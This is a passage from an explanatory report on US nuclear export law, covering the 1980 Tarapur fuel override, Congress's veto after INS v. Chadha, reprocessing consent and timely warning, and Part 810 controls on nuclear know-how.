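The NRC refused all seven applications on May 16. Its decision, *In the Matter of Edlow International Company* (1980), is named after the firm that acted as India's agent. The commission found that the fuel failed the comprehensive-safeguards test and that India's conditional promises fell short of the ordinary criteria for both the fuel and the parts. The vote was 4–0, and the absent fifth commissioner, Richard Kennedy, agreed with the result. The commissioners added that the refusal was not a recommendation on whether the exports should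 go ahead, because that decision now belonged to the President.

### What the Justice Department decided

Carter's counsel asked the Justice Department whether Section 128 limited the President as well as the NRC. If it did, Carter could not use the override for exports to India, which had not accepted comprehensive safeguards.

In *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (June 6, 1980), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Sections 127 and 128 bind only the NRC and that the President's only test is the one in Section 126b(2). He could consider the safeguards policy, and could even rely on his own view that the grace period covered these exports, but he did not have to decide whether it did.

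The lawyers acknowledged a respectable argument for the opposite view. Section 127 adopts criteria that "will govern exports," and Section 128 provides that "no such export shall be made" without comprehensive safeguards. Neither phrase is limited to exports that the NRC licenses. A House committee had also reported that the criteria would apply uniformly to all US nuclear exports.

The lawyers replied that this reading would conflict with the President's role under Section 126. That seems right. The NRC sends him an application when it cannot find that the export meets the criteria, so a President bound by the same criteria could hardly ever approve one. The same House report had promised a "workable" way to resolve disagreements between the NRC and the executive branch. Even Gilinsky and Bradford, the commissioners most opposed to the Indian exports, had written that the criteria did not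 apply to the President.

The opinion left the President wide discretion, because the lawyers accepted that he could order an export "for foreign policy, national security or other reasons" if he made the required finding. They offered no view on whether Congress could constitutionally block him by concurrent resolution.

### Two votes in the Senate

Carter signed Executive Order 12218 on June 19, authorizing the export of the parts and 39,718 kilograms of fuel. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) insisted that the applications fell within the grace period and that his order therefore set no precedent for exempting a country from comprehensive safeguards. This may be why he did not use the Section 128 waiver, which would have meant conceding that India needed an exemption.

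President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had correctly warned him that the NRC's unanimous vote would make Congress harder to persuade. In September the foreign affairs committees of both houses voted against the sale, the Senate committee by 8 to 7, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House votes to block A-fuel sale to India*. On September 18 the full House voted 298 to 98 to block it. Opponents of the shipment had gained more than 100 votes since 1978.

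The Senate rejected the resolution 48 to 46 on September 24, 97 calendar days after Carter's order, so the export could proceed. The *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published history of the period quotes a newspaper account of Carter telephoning wavering senators from Air Force One.

Carter then authorized the Secretary of State to set the "time, terms and conditions" of exports approved under the override. This raised the further legal question of whether the executive branch could change an export after Congress had reviewed it. The White House counsel's office thought the President's claim to set such terms was defensible, according to the summary of a January 1981 memorandum in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The President's Power to Set the Terms and Conditions of Nuclear Exports* (1981).

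### France takes over the supply

The 1980 order secured Tarapur's fuel only briefly. India still refused comprehensive safeguards, so each new application would have needed another override or a waiver. In April 1981, NZPA's *U.S. ‘has cut Indian N-link’* cited an Indian newspaper report that the Reagan administration had decided to end the 1963 agreement.

The United States and India found a less abrupt solution. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament, that Washington had proposed in July that France supply the fuel instead. Under the plan described in The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image*, India would reprocess the American fuel already at Tarapur only under international safeguards. France and India reached an agreement that November.

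Replacement parts remained a problem. In mid-1983 Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would supply safety-related parts if India could not get them elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) reported that the administration was asking other countries first, to avoid a clash with Congress.

### Was Carter right to overrule the NRC?

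Carter's best argument was about the fuel India already had. By Gilinsky's account, India had about 200 tons and could separate more than a ton of plutonium from it. Carter feared that if the United States stopped deliveries, India would accuse it of breaking the agreement and claim to be free to reprocess the old fuel. Continued supply would keep American controls in place and the two governments talking. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

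Kennedy agreed that the NRC had to refuse the licenses but said he would support an override. He thought unreliable American supply could push buyers toward other sellers or toward building their own fuel plants. He also harshly criticized the system, writing that foreign governments could not be expected to understand how an agency outside the President's control could reject the advice of his senior diplomats, only for the President to reverse the agency's decision.

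Gilinsky thought the override would "gravely" impair the law, because other countries would soon ask for the same treatment. He doubted that India needed the fuel urgently, since he understood that it had enough to run Tarapur until early 1983. He also objected that the State Department had told the NRC, before it decided, that the President was prepared to authorize the export anyway.

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, attacked Carter's argument about the old fuel at the Senate hearings. He described the plutonium in it as a hostage and India's position as close to blackmail. He said the agreement would expire in 1993 anyway, and India could then do what it wanted. Further shipments would only add to the material in dispute. The claim that a cutoff would break an American promise was also questionable. Gilinsky and Bradford had pointed out in 1979 that India's fuel contract required it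 to comply with US laws, including later changes to them.

Later events partly support each side. The fuel did not persuade India to accept comprehensive safeguards, which was one of Carter's hopes. The historian Jayita Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, likewise judges that Carter's 1978 visit to India was a public relations victory that achieved little of substance. But the override gained about two years, and the French arrangement then kept safeguards on the spent fuel, the control Carter most feared losing. Nobody can know whether India would have reprocessed the spent fuel without safeguards if two senators had changed their votes. The rush of exemptions that Gilinsky predicted does not seem to have followed.

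The NRC voted 4–0 to refuse the license, but the fuel was exported anyway, which weakens the case for the NRC's independence. The refusal did force Carter to defend the export in public and put a good deal of political effort into saving it. That seems a real restraint on a President, though much of it depended on Congress's power to block him.

### What remains of Congress's veto

Carter had doubted that Congress could constitutionally overturn his decisions without giving him a chance to veto the resolution. In June 1983 the Supreme Court adopted much the same view in *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had voted on its own to reverse a decision that let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that because such a vote changed people's legal rights, the measure had to pass both houses and then be presented to the President, as the Constitution requires for laws.

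A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a decision striking down a veto of this kind. The vetoes in Sections 126b(2) and 128 have the same defect. Congress now uses joint resolutions, which go to the President, to review 123 agreements and waivers of the conduct rules in Section 129. It has left the old wording in Sections 126b(2) and 128, and the House Manual merely advises readers to consider them in light of *Chadha*.

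If the veto is invalid, the President's power to authorize the export might be invalid too, because Congress granted the two together. Justice William Rehnquist made a similar argument in his dissent in *Chadha*. Courts have generally removed the veto and left the rest of the law in force. On that approach, the President would keep the override, and probably the duty to report to Congress and wait 60 days, but Congress could no longer stop him by concurrent resolution.

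Congress could still pass a law against a particular export, but the President could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Opponents had that margin in the House in 1980. In the Senate, where 94 members voted, they had 46 votes, short of the 48 they needed then and the 63 they would have needed to override a veto.

No President appears to have used the override since Carter. The notes to Section 126 in the U.S. Code reproduce only two such orders, both issued by Carter for Tarapur. The later orders listed there are yearly EURATOM extensions, made under a different provision. One likely reason overrides are so rare is that the NRC and the executive branch seldom disagree. By March 1979, the NRC had considered more than a hundred major export applications and sent only one to the President.

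## What say does the United States keep after the export?

In the Tarapur dispute, Carter worried most about the fuel already in India, which India could not reprocess without American consent. Every 123 agreement gives the United States this kind of consent right over the supplied material and any special nuclear material made with it. The NRC's license criteria largely match these rights.

Suppose Singapore has run its American reactor for ten years. The used fuel now contains plutonium that formed in the reactor. Singapore needs US consent to send the fuel to a French company that would separate the plutonium, and needs consent again to bring the plutonium back. Officials call such material "US-obligated" because the conditions of a US agreement still apply to it after it changes hands.

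The conditions can apply to plutonium that has never been in the United States. In January 1993 a Japanese ship, the *Akatsuki Maru*, completed a two-month voyage from France with 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide. A French plant had separated the plutonium from used fuel that Japan had originally obtained from the United States. As GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993) explains, Japan therefore had to meet the security terms of its 1988 agreement with Washington. (The GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

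### What is a subsequent arrangement?

The United States normally gives its consent through a "subsequent arrangement," which puts a 123 agreement into practice. Section 131 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, defines this as an arrangement that a US agency makes concerning cooperation with another nation or group of nations, and that involves:

- contracts to supply nuclear materials and equipment;
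- approvals for a recipient to retransfer material, facilities or technology, where the agreement requires prior approval;
- distribution of nuclear materials and equipment outside the usual export licensing procedures;
- physical security;
- storage or disposal of used fuel;
- the application of safeguards; or
- anything else the President finds important for preventing proliferation.

Subsequent arrangements under Section 131 do not include purely private contracts. The section's list of these arrangements does not mention reprocessing, but a later part treats reprocessing approvals as subsequent arrangements and sets the strictest conditions for them.

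The Secretary of Energy decides, but needs the Secretary of State's concurrence and must consult the NRC and the Secretary of Defense. The State Department leads any policy negotiations over used fuel or retransfers. The Energy Department then publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, with a written finding that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security." The arrangement cannot take effect for at least 15 days after the notice.

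If any of the four agencies thinks the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department must write an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement on whether the safeguards and the promises of peaceful use are adequate. The State Department has 60 days, and the Energy Department cannot publish its notice until it receives the statement or the time runs out. Before Congress amended the law in 1998, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could choose whether to prepare a statement. Now the NRC or the Defense Department can require one even if the State Department does not want to write it.

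Many of these arrangements are small. In the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2006), officials approved sending five used fuel rods containing 85 grams of plutonium from Sweden to Norway, where a research institute wanted to examine them before returning them. The Department of Energy (2020) published a notice about 147 grams of highly enriched uranium under the agreement with Japan, but in the same month it also gave notice of a retransfer of 5,250 tonnes of natural uranium from the Canadian company Cameco.

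Congress has a larger role when the arrangement involves reprocessing. The Secretary of Energy must send the foreign affairs committees a report giving the reasons for approving:

- the retransfer of used fuel to a third country for reprocessing;
- the reprocessing itself; or
- any later retransfer of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium.

The Secretary must then wait 15 days of continuous session, or 15 calendar days if the President finds an emergency. Congress can block one of these approvals only by passing an ordinary law.

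### How much warning is enough?

The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the rough amount of plutonium from which a country could make one bomb. The 500-gram threshold is a sixteenth of that.

Section 131 sets a further test for retransfers above this threshold to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and for reprocessing in newer plants. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the approval would not significantly raise the risk of proliferation. They must give the most weight to *timely warning*, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

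The test is weaker for plants that had processed power reactor fuel, or received US approval to do so, before March 10, 1978. The Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions for these plants.

Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator Glenn, worked out a way to measure timely warning, which GAO's *B-219816* (1988) describes. *Conversion time* is how long the country would need to make an explosive from the diverted material. *Detection time* is how long the United States would take to learn of the diversion. The difference between them is the warning time:

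warning time = conversion time − detection time

The warning is timely if it is longer than the *reaction time*, which is how long the United States would need to organize an effective diplomatic response. If a country needed ten weeks to build a bomb and inspectors would notice the missing plutonium after three, the United States would have seven weeks' warning. That would be too late if diplomats needed eight weeks to stop the project.

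Conventional reprocessing does badly on this test because it produces separated plutonium, which needs little further work before it can be used in a weapon. In 1977 a House committee thought nobody could confidently expect more than a few days or weeks of warning from it. The House bill would have made timely warning an absolute condition, which could have ruled out nearly all reprocessing. The Carter administration objected, and Congress instead made timely warning the most important factor in a broader judgment. The Senate report explained that a strong combination of other factors, such as the country's nonproliferation record or its alliance with the United States, could make up for a lack of timely warning.

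This compromise allowed officials to rely on political factors. In the mid-1980s the Energy Department approved plutonium retransfers to Switzerland and Japan. Its two reports to Congress used almost identical language on timely warning and offered only the presence of IAEA safeguards as evidence. Glenn complained that officials had based their decision on political factors. The NRC agreed with the department that the transfers posed no significant risk, but it thought timely warning was essentially a technical question.

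The GAO took a position between the two. It accepted that political knowledge could matter, because American intelligence might discover a plan to divert the material before anyone carried it out. In Weiss's formula, detection time would be negative, and the warning time would be longer than the conversion time. But officials still had to estimate how quickly the country could build a weapon, because without that estimate "timely warning" could mean little more than trust in a friendly government. Neither report showed that they had made the estimate.

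### One shipment from Australia to France

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) gives a good example of how consent works in practice. (The agency is part of the Energy Department.) The Australian government's nuclear research organization wanted to send used fuel from its OPAL research reactor near Sydney to Orano, a French company, for reprocessing at La Hague. The shipment consisted of:

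| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Used fuel assemblies | 186 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 425.1 kilograms |
| Uranium-235 within it | 47.7 kilograms (11.22 percent) |
| Plutonium | 4.0 kilograms |

The acting head of the agency signed the approval on April 30, and the *Federal Register* published it on May 8. It could take effect only after a 15-day public notice period and 15 days of continuous session of Congress, which could run at the same time. Two 123 agreements governed the approval because the fuel was moving from Australia to EURATOM.

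Orano would own the recovered uranium and plutonium. It would have to either use the plutonium in mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium, for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or dispose of it on terms acceptable to the United States. The American conditions therefore still applied after the plutonium had changed country, owner and chemical form.

The agency found that the arrangement would not harm the common defense and security, and would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In its public notice, it gave the exact amount of plutonium being moved, but it did not explain the second finding or mention timely warning. These omissions matter less for France, which already has nuclear weapons, than they would for a country without them.

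### From single approvals to 30-year consent

Before 1978, US officials approved such requests "almost as a matter of course," according to a law journal article quoted in Eldon Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2019). The Carter administration began to examine each one. The first approval under Section 131, in August 1978, let Japan send used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing.

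This gave Washington regular influence over its partners' plans but made those plans harder to carry out. A reprocessing plant takes years to build and runs for decades, and its owners could not know whether the next American administration would let them use it. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would approve some programs for their whole lifetime. It wrote this *advance consent* into new agreements, starting with Sweden and Norway.

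| Partner | What the United States approved in advance | What still needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Norway, Finland (1984–85) | Sending used fuel to the UK or France for reprocessing | Any return or use of the plutonium |
| Japan (1988) | Reprocessing in Japan, the UK or France; return of the plutonium to Japan | Use of further plants outside Japan |
| EURATOM (1996) | Reprocessing at any plant EURATOM designates | At least some transfers out of EURATOM |
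| India (2008 and 2010) | Reprocessing in two new plants under IAEA safeguards | Reprocessing in any further plant |

The consent that the United States gave **Japan** covered plants that Japan had not yet built. To add one, Japan notifies the United States, which has 30 days to acknowledge the notice. The United States can confirm only that it received the notice, so it cannot use the acknowledgment to object.

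The EURATOM agreement went further. Greenberg argues that it "abandoned all pretense" of complying with the law, because Article 8 authorizes reprocessing and other activities without first reserving a US right of consent. He slightly overstates the loss, since the Energy Department still had to approve the 2006 transfer of the five fuel rods out of EURATOM.

**India's** agreement leaves more to later decisions. The 2008 agreement gave India consent to reprocess fuel, but only in a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. In July 2010, the two governments signed a subsequent arrangement that set the procedures for two such plants, including visits by American officials to check physical security. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to pass a joint resolution against it, but did not. Kerr and Nikitin write that Congress must receive a new arrangement if India wants to reprocess this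 fuel in another plant.

### Is advance consent legal?

Greenberg thinks it probably isn't, based on the wording of Sections 123 and 131. Section 123 requires a partner to promise not to reprocess US-obligated material "without the prior approval of the United States." If the agreement itself grants that approval for 30 years, he argues, the promise is empty. Section 131 refers to *subsequent* arrangements made *under* an agreement, which suggests that Congress expected them to come later. It also requires officials to judge whether an approval would add to the risk that exists "at the time that approval is requested," which they can hardly do for a shipment 25 years away.

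He also points out that before 1978 the law prohibited retransfers "except as specified in the agreement." Congress removed this exception, and he infers that it no longer wanted agreements to contain such approvals.

The GAO considered much of the same evidence in B-219816 and reached a less sweeping conclusion. It agreed that Congress had probably expected approvals to come one at a time, but it found nothing in the Act that required this or specified which document the approval had to be in. An agreement could therefore include advance consent if it met the requirements of both Section 123 and Section 131, including the judgments on proliferation risk and timely warning. Without that condition, an administration could avoid the stricter tests by putting its approval in a different document.

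On this basis the GAO upheld the consents for Sweden, Norway and Finland. The reprocessing would take place in Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons, and the plutonium could not return without separate US approval. But the GAO faulted the procedure because the executive branch had not published notices in the *Federal Register* and there was no sign that it had consulted the Defense Department.

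A month later, GAO's *B-230201* (1988) concluded that the agreement with Japan failed the same test, meeting neither Section 123's consent requirements nor the timely warning standard. The Energy and State Departments had admitted that Japan had enough nuclear material for a bomb and most of the necessary technology, but they argued that Japan would still have to reassign key specialists and buy unusual equipment abroad, and that the United States would notice. GAO replied that nobody could be confident this would remain true for 30 years.

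President Reagan had told Congress that the agreement met every legal requirement, in a message published by the Reagan Library (1987). His officials saw no real difference between promising to approve reprocessing under certain conditions and approving it at the outset under the same conditions. But if the United States has only promised its approval, each request still requires a public notice and a report to Congress, whereas once it has approved, the executive branch alone decides whether anything has gone wrong.

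The GAO's reading of what the Act forbids seems better than Greenberg's. Consent with conditions can be meaningful. The consent given to Sweden could end if the proliferation risk grew, and it left the plutonium under American control. But the two readings differ little for Japan, because Greenberg's point about the time of the request is essentially the GAO's reason for rejecting the Japanese agreement. The administration had no convincing answer to that point.

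The agreement took effect anyway. The NRC and the Secretary of Defense opposed it, but a Senate resolution to disapprove it failed by 53 votes to 30. The courts have not settled the issue either. Senator Alan Cranston and others sued over the Swedish and Norwegian agreements, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question.

Greenberg concedes that a new lawsuit would almost certainly fail, because courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws and Congress has accepted the policy for decades. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, which weakens his first reason. Congress's long acceptance and the 1985 ruling would still be serious obstacles.

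### What makes consent rights enforceable?

US officials cannot enter a Japanese plant and remove the plutonium. Consent rights work partly because nuclear material is easy to account for. Plant operators weigh and measure it, governments keep records of it, and IAEA inspectors check those records. Moving the Australian fuel to La Hague also removes it from Sydney. A computer file can be copied while the original stays where it was, which is one difficulty in attaching similar rights to AI model weights.

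The IAEA's inspectors look for diversion and do not enforce American consent rights. If a country reprocessed US-obligated fuel without permission, but did so openly in an inspected plant and kept the plutonium there, the IAEA might find nothing wrong. The United States would have to notice the breach and respond itself.

The United States also has to know which material it has rights over. Plants mix uranium from several suppliers, and one batch looks much like another, so "US-obligated" is partly an accounting label. In February 1996, while Congress was considering the EURATOM agreement, Victor Rezendes testified for the GAO about concerns with the US system for tracking exported nuclear material (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1996).

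Washington's main sanction is to stop further supplies. This works best on a country that needs American fuel or parts and cannot easily buy them elsewhere. India had few alternatives in 1980, but the threat of a cutoff did not persuade it to accept full inspections.

Consenting to reprocessing can also make a partner less dependent on American supplies. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* against the Japan agreement, from a research group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated that the United States had consent rights over more than 80 percent of Japan's plutonium. Under the agreement, the United States was giving up its control over individual shipments, and Japan would need less American uranium as it used that plutonium for fuel.

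The formal remedies are hard to use against an ally. Under the Japan agreement, the United States can demand its material back after a serious breach. It must first consult Japan and consider the economic effects, and then pay fair market value for whatever it recovers. It can suspend its advance consent only in "the most extreme circumstances," and for no longer than necessary. A President would probably hesitate to do either over a breach that fell well short of a weapons program.

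Greenberg notes that nothing in the law prevents the United States from going back to reviewing each request, but Japan and EURATOM already have U.S. consent in binding agreements. The agreement with Japan has passed its original 30-year term and now continues until one side ends it. The EURATOM agreement reached 30 years in April 2026 and provides for automatic five-year renewals. To regain case-by-case control, the United States would have to persuade these partners to give up the consent they already have, or threaten to end the agreements under which it supplies them.

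## How does the Energy Department control nuclear know-how?

Section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Secretary of Energy authorize Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad. Without that authorization, such help is illegal unless a cooperation agreement specifically allows it. Part 810 sets out how the Secretary uses this power.

The ban covers indirect help, and power reactors make plutonium, so it applies to anyone who helps a foreign utility design or operate a reactor. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* (2021 edition) lists the activities the ban covers. The list starts where uranium concentrate leaves the mill and continues through conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, heavy water and reprocessing. It also includes technology for any equipment specially designed for those activities.

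### What counts as technology?

Part 810 defines technology as the assistance or technical data required for the "development, production or use" of a listed plant or its special equipment. Development means everything before production, from design concepts to prototypes. Production includes construction, manufacture, inspection and quality assurance. Use means any one of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing.

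For the Singapore reactor, this would cover an engineer who explains the core design at a bid meeting, a specialist who advises on welding the pressure vessel, and an instructor who trains the operators, even if none of them hands over a document.

A company can't avoid these rules by moving the work to a foreign office. When the Department of Energy rewrote them in 2015, it explained that a foreign national or an American company's overseas subsidiary can be a "person" covered by the ban. American companies are responsible for their foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees to the extent they control them.

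Part 810's main exclusion is for public knowledge. The exclusion covers information that anyone can obtain without restriction, technology that has been published or prepared for publication, and the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Proprietary research and industrial design do not count as fundamental research. A professor can therefore publish a paper on reactor physics but may need authorization to advise a foreign utility privately on the same subject.

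Because the law focuses on special nuclear material, Part 810 also excludes uranium mining and milling, most work on fusion reactors, and the production of medical isotopes without special nuclear material. It does not cover exports that the NRC, State or Commerce has already authorized.

### Which activities need an application?

Like the NRC, the Department of Energy gives standing permission for some activities and reviews others case by case. The standing permissions in the Code of Federal Regulations include two "fast-track" procedures, which require advance notice but not a full application.

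| Level | Examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Part 810 | Published information; fundamental research results; uranium mining | Nothing under Part 810 |
| General authorization | Ordinary reactor technology for listed countries; extracting the medical isotope molybdenum-99, with limits | Report within 30 days of starting |
| General authorization, fast track | Help in a radiological emergency; operational safety advice for existing foreign reactors under safeguards | Give notice first; wait up to 48 hours for an objection in an emergency, or for written approval within 45 days for safety advice |
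| Specific authorization | Ordinary reactor technology for unlisted countries; sensitive technology for any country | Apply and wait for the Secretary's decision |

For most trade in ordinary reactor technology, the type of authorization needed depends on whether the buyer's country is on the list in Part 810's appendix. Before 2015, the regulation listed the countries to which exports needed specific authorization. It now lists the countries that are exempt from that requirement, so exports to unlisted countries need case-by-case approval by default.

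The fast track for safety exists because a company's safety advice may be too urgent to wait for a full review. It can cover work such as probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely different accidents are. The company must identify the safety standards its advice will address, so it cannot qualify simply by labeling a design contract "safety assistance."

A general authorization does not cover an activity if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the activity is intended to help build or test a nuclear explosive. Neither a general nor a specific authorization permits the transfer of classified information.

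A company that is unsure how the rules classify its work can ask the department's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, which normally replies within 30 days. The office's advice does not bind the department. For a binding answer, the company needs a written interpretation from the department's General Counsel or another interpretation that the Secretary has authorized in writing.

### What goes into a specific authorization?

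Singapore was not on the country list in the 2021 edition, so our company would have had to apply to the National Nuclear Security Administration to give the Singapore utility detailed reactor designs that year.

The letter must identify the company and disclose any foreign ownership or control. It must name the recipient and the plant, describe the proposed work and give its approximate value. The description must be detailed enough for officials to compare the technology with what the recipient's country already has and with what other suppliers offer. The company must mark any information in the letter whose publication would seriously hurt its competitive position.

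The Secretary of Energy then decides whether the activity would be "inimical to the interest of the United States." The Secretary needs the State Department's concurrence to approve it, and must consult the NRC, Commerce and Defense but can approve the transfer over their objections.

The NRC therefore has a much weaker role here than in reactor exports. A dispute like the one over Tarapur could hardly arise, because the Secretaries of Energy and State both work for the President, who needs no special power to override them. Part 810 also has no procedure for public comments or hearings on an application.

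The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization* lists ten factors that the Secretary must take into account:

- whether a 123 agreement covering exports to the country is in force;
- whether the country has joined the NPT or otherwise adheres to it;
- whether it is in good standing with its acknowledged nonproliferation commitments;
- whether it fully complies with its NPT obligations;
- whether it has IAEA safeguards in force on all its peaceful nuclear material;
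- whether other controls or conditions apply, including whether its government has authorized the recipient to receive and use the technology;
- how significant the technology is compared with the country's existing abilities;
- whether the technology belongs to an existing multinational enrichment venture or its supply chain;
- whether comparable help is available elsewhere; and
- any other relevant political, economic, competitive or security interests of the United States, including treaty obligations on either side.

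The regulation sets no fixed weights for these factors and no minimum score, so the lack of a 123 agreement does not necessarily rule out approval. The NRC cannot weigh its export criteria against each other in this way, because a reactor export must meet all of them.

Some factors depend more on the project than on the country's record. Training in routine reactor maintenance would add little in Japan, which has run reactors for decades, but could matter more in a country building its first one. If other countries offer similar help, that is a reason to approve a transfer, since an American refusal may only send the buyer to Russia or France. This argument is reasonable for ordinary reactor training but much weaker for dangerous technology, because every supplier could use its competitors as an excuse to sell.

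The last factor explicitly includes competitiveness, so the Secretary can consider American jobs and market share as well as proliferation risk. This gives the Secretary more discretion than the NRC has, but it makes the decisions harder to predict or challenge.

The United States may also ask the recipient's government for assurances that it will use the technology peacefully and not pass it on without consent. Part 810 expressly requires written nonproliferation assurances for enrichment projects. For ordinary reactor projects, such assurances fall under the factor about other controls and conditions. A customer can lose access to the technology if its government refuses to give these assurances.

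### Why sensitive nuclear technology is different

The Secretary has much less room to balance the factors against one another when an export involves sensitive nuclear technology, because the export must also meet Sections 127 and 128 of the Act. Comprehensive safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state, normally just one of the ten factors, become a requirement, though the President can waive it.

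The Department of Energy requires specific authorization for help with enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, plutonium fuel, or reactors designed mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, whichever country receives it. An American company can send ordinary reactor designs to Canada under the general authorization, but needs the Secretary's approval before it helps a Canadian company enrich uranium.

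The Secretary must consider four more factors before approving sensitive technology. The first is whether the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, or equivalent measures. An Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to sites that the country has not declared. The other factors are whether the IAEA has found the country in serious breach of its safeguards obligations, whether the country adheres to nuclear safety conventions, and whether it follows international export rules, including the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export policies.

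For enrichment, Part 810 sets four conditions:

- The recipient's government must give written nonproliferation assurances.
- The recipient must accept the equipment or plant on terms that prevent unauthorized copying.
- The project must not produce uranium enriched above 20 percent.
- Security arrangements must protect it from misuse or unlawful transfer.

The second condition leads to what engineers call a "black box" arrangement, in which the customer can run the machines without learning how to build them. An applicant must show that it will avoid transferring design or manufacturing know-how as far as practicable. It may share only what the customer needs to install and operate the plant safely or to satisfy its own regulators.

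A black box separates using a technology from knowing how to reproduce it, but never perfectly. Operators still learn how a plant behaves and how to keep it working. The restriction also gets harder to maintain if they have to make major repairs without the supplier.

### When the foreigner is already in the United States

A Singaporean engineer who joins a company in Pennsylvania needs authorization if her job gives her access to controlled reactor technology and Singapore is not on the list. If the technology is sensitive, citizens of listed countries need authorization too. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

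For a foreign national from an unlisted country who works at an NRC-licensed plant, the general authorization applies if four conditions hold:

- She lawfully works for an American employer in the United States, as an employee or under contract.
- She has signed a confidentiality agreement.
- She has "unescorted access" under NRC rules, which lets her move around the plant without an escort.
- Her employer reports her access to the Department of Energy.

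The department added this general authorization in 2015. It spares someone who has already passed the NRC's access checks a second full review. It does not cover sensitive technology, and it usually would not help someone in a reactor company's design office, because such offices are not normally NRC-licensed facilities.

Otherwise, the company must apply for specific authorization. It has to describe the technology, explain why the engineer needs it and set out how it will control access. It must also give her education, work history and immigration status, and list every country where she has lived for more than six months. She has to sign a promise not to disclose the technology without the department's permission. She must also promise never to use it for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after she leaves the job.

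This is a sensible way to control access inside the company, but the promise is hard to enforce once she returns home. The exclusion for permanent residents has a similar weakness. A resident could learn the technology without needing an authorization and later move abroad, although using it to help a foreign plant might then require one. Applying the same checks to everyone with foreign ties would be much more intrusive and would restrict people the law otherwise treats as part of the American workforce.

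### Reports and penalties

A company must report to the Department of Energy within 30 days of starting an authorized activity, whether the authorization is general or specific. For a specific authorization, it must also report when the work ends, or if it decides not to use the authorization. A general authorization requires written assurance that the recipient has agreed to certain limits on later transfers. If a new transfer would fall outside the general authorization, the American company must first get the department's written approval.

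The government learns from these reports where technology has gone, but usually only after the first transfer. The department can ask for more information at any time. It can also suspend or revoke an authorization, though this stops only future help. It can do so because of a false statement or a missing report, or because it later finds the activity inimical to US interests.

Before 2023, the department could revoke authorizations, and prosecutors could bring criminal cases for willful violations, but the department had no procedures for imposing civil fines under Part 810. A 2023 rule created those procedures, using authority that Congress had clarified in a 2018 law. The rule applies to violations on or after February 13, 2023.

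Emailing the drawings of the Singapore pressure vessel, as in the earlier example, would be one violation under this rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked whether each day the customer kept the data would count as another. The department said it would not, because the violation was sending the data. But if a company gave an unauthorized foreign national access to controlled information for five days in a row, the violation would continue, and the department could impose a separate penalty for each day.

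The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised the maximum fine to $127,973 per violation from December 27, 2024, so the five days of access could cost up to $639,865. The actual fine depends on how serious the violation was, how far the company was to blame, whether it reported itself, and what it can afford. The department encourages companies to report a violation within 30 days of discovering it.

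Several companies and industry groups wanted the department to fine only willful violations, or to exempt mistakes such as an employee breaking company policy. It refused, explaining that the Act creates strict liability and that a negligent transfer can damage national security as much as a deliberate one. The department can, however, take an honest mistake into account when it sets the fine. Companies do not learn to recognize controlled information from strict liability alone.

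A company can contest a fine before an administrative judge, and the department must then prove that the violation more likely than not occurred. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration makes the final decision and can uphold or reduce the fine, but not increase it.

A single fine would be small compared with a reactor contract worth billions of dollars. Losing an authorization could hurt a company much more, because its engineers would have to stop work. People who willfully violate Section 57 face up to ten years in prison, or life if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

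### Authorizations for Saudi Arabia before an agreement

Between late 2017 and early 2019, the Department of Energy issued seven specific authorizations for American companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, which had no 123 agreement with the United States. The companies could do preliminary work and compete for the country's planned reactors, but they could not ship a reactor.

Some of the other factors counted in the kingdom's favor. It belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Other countries were also competing to supply its reactors.

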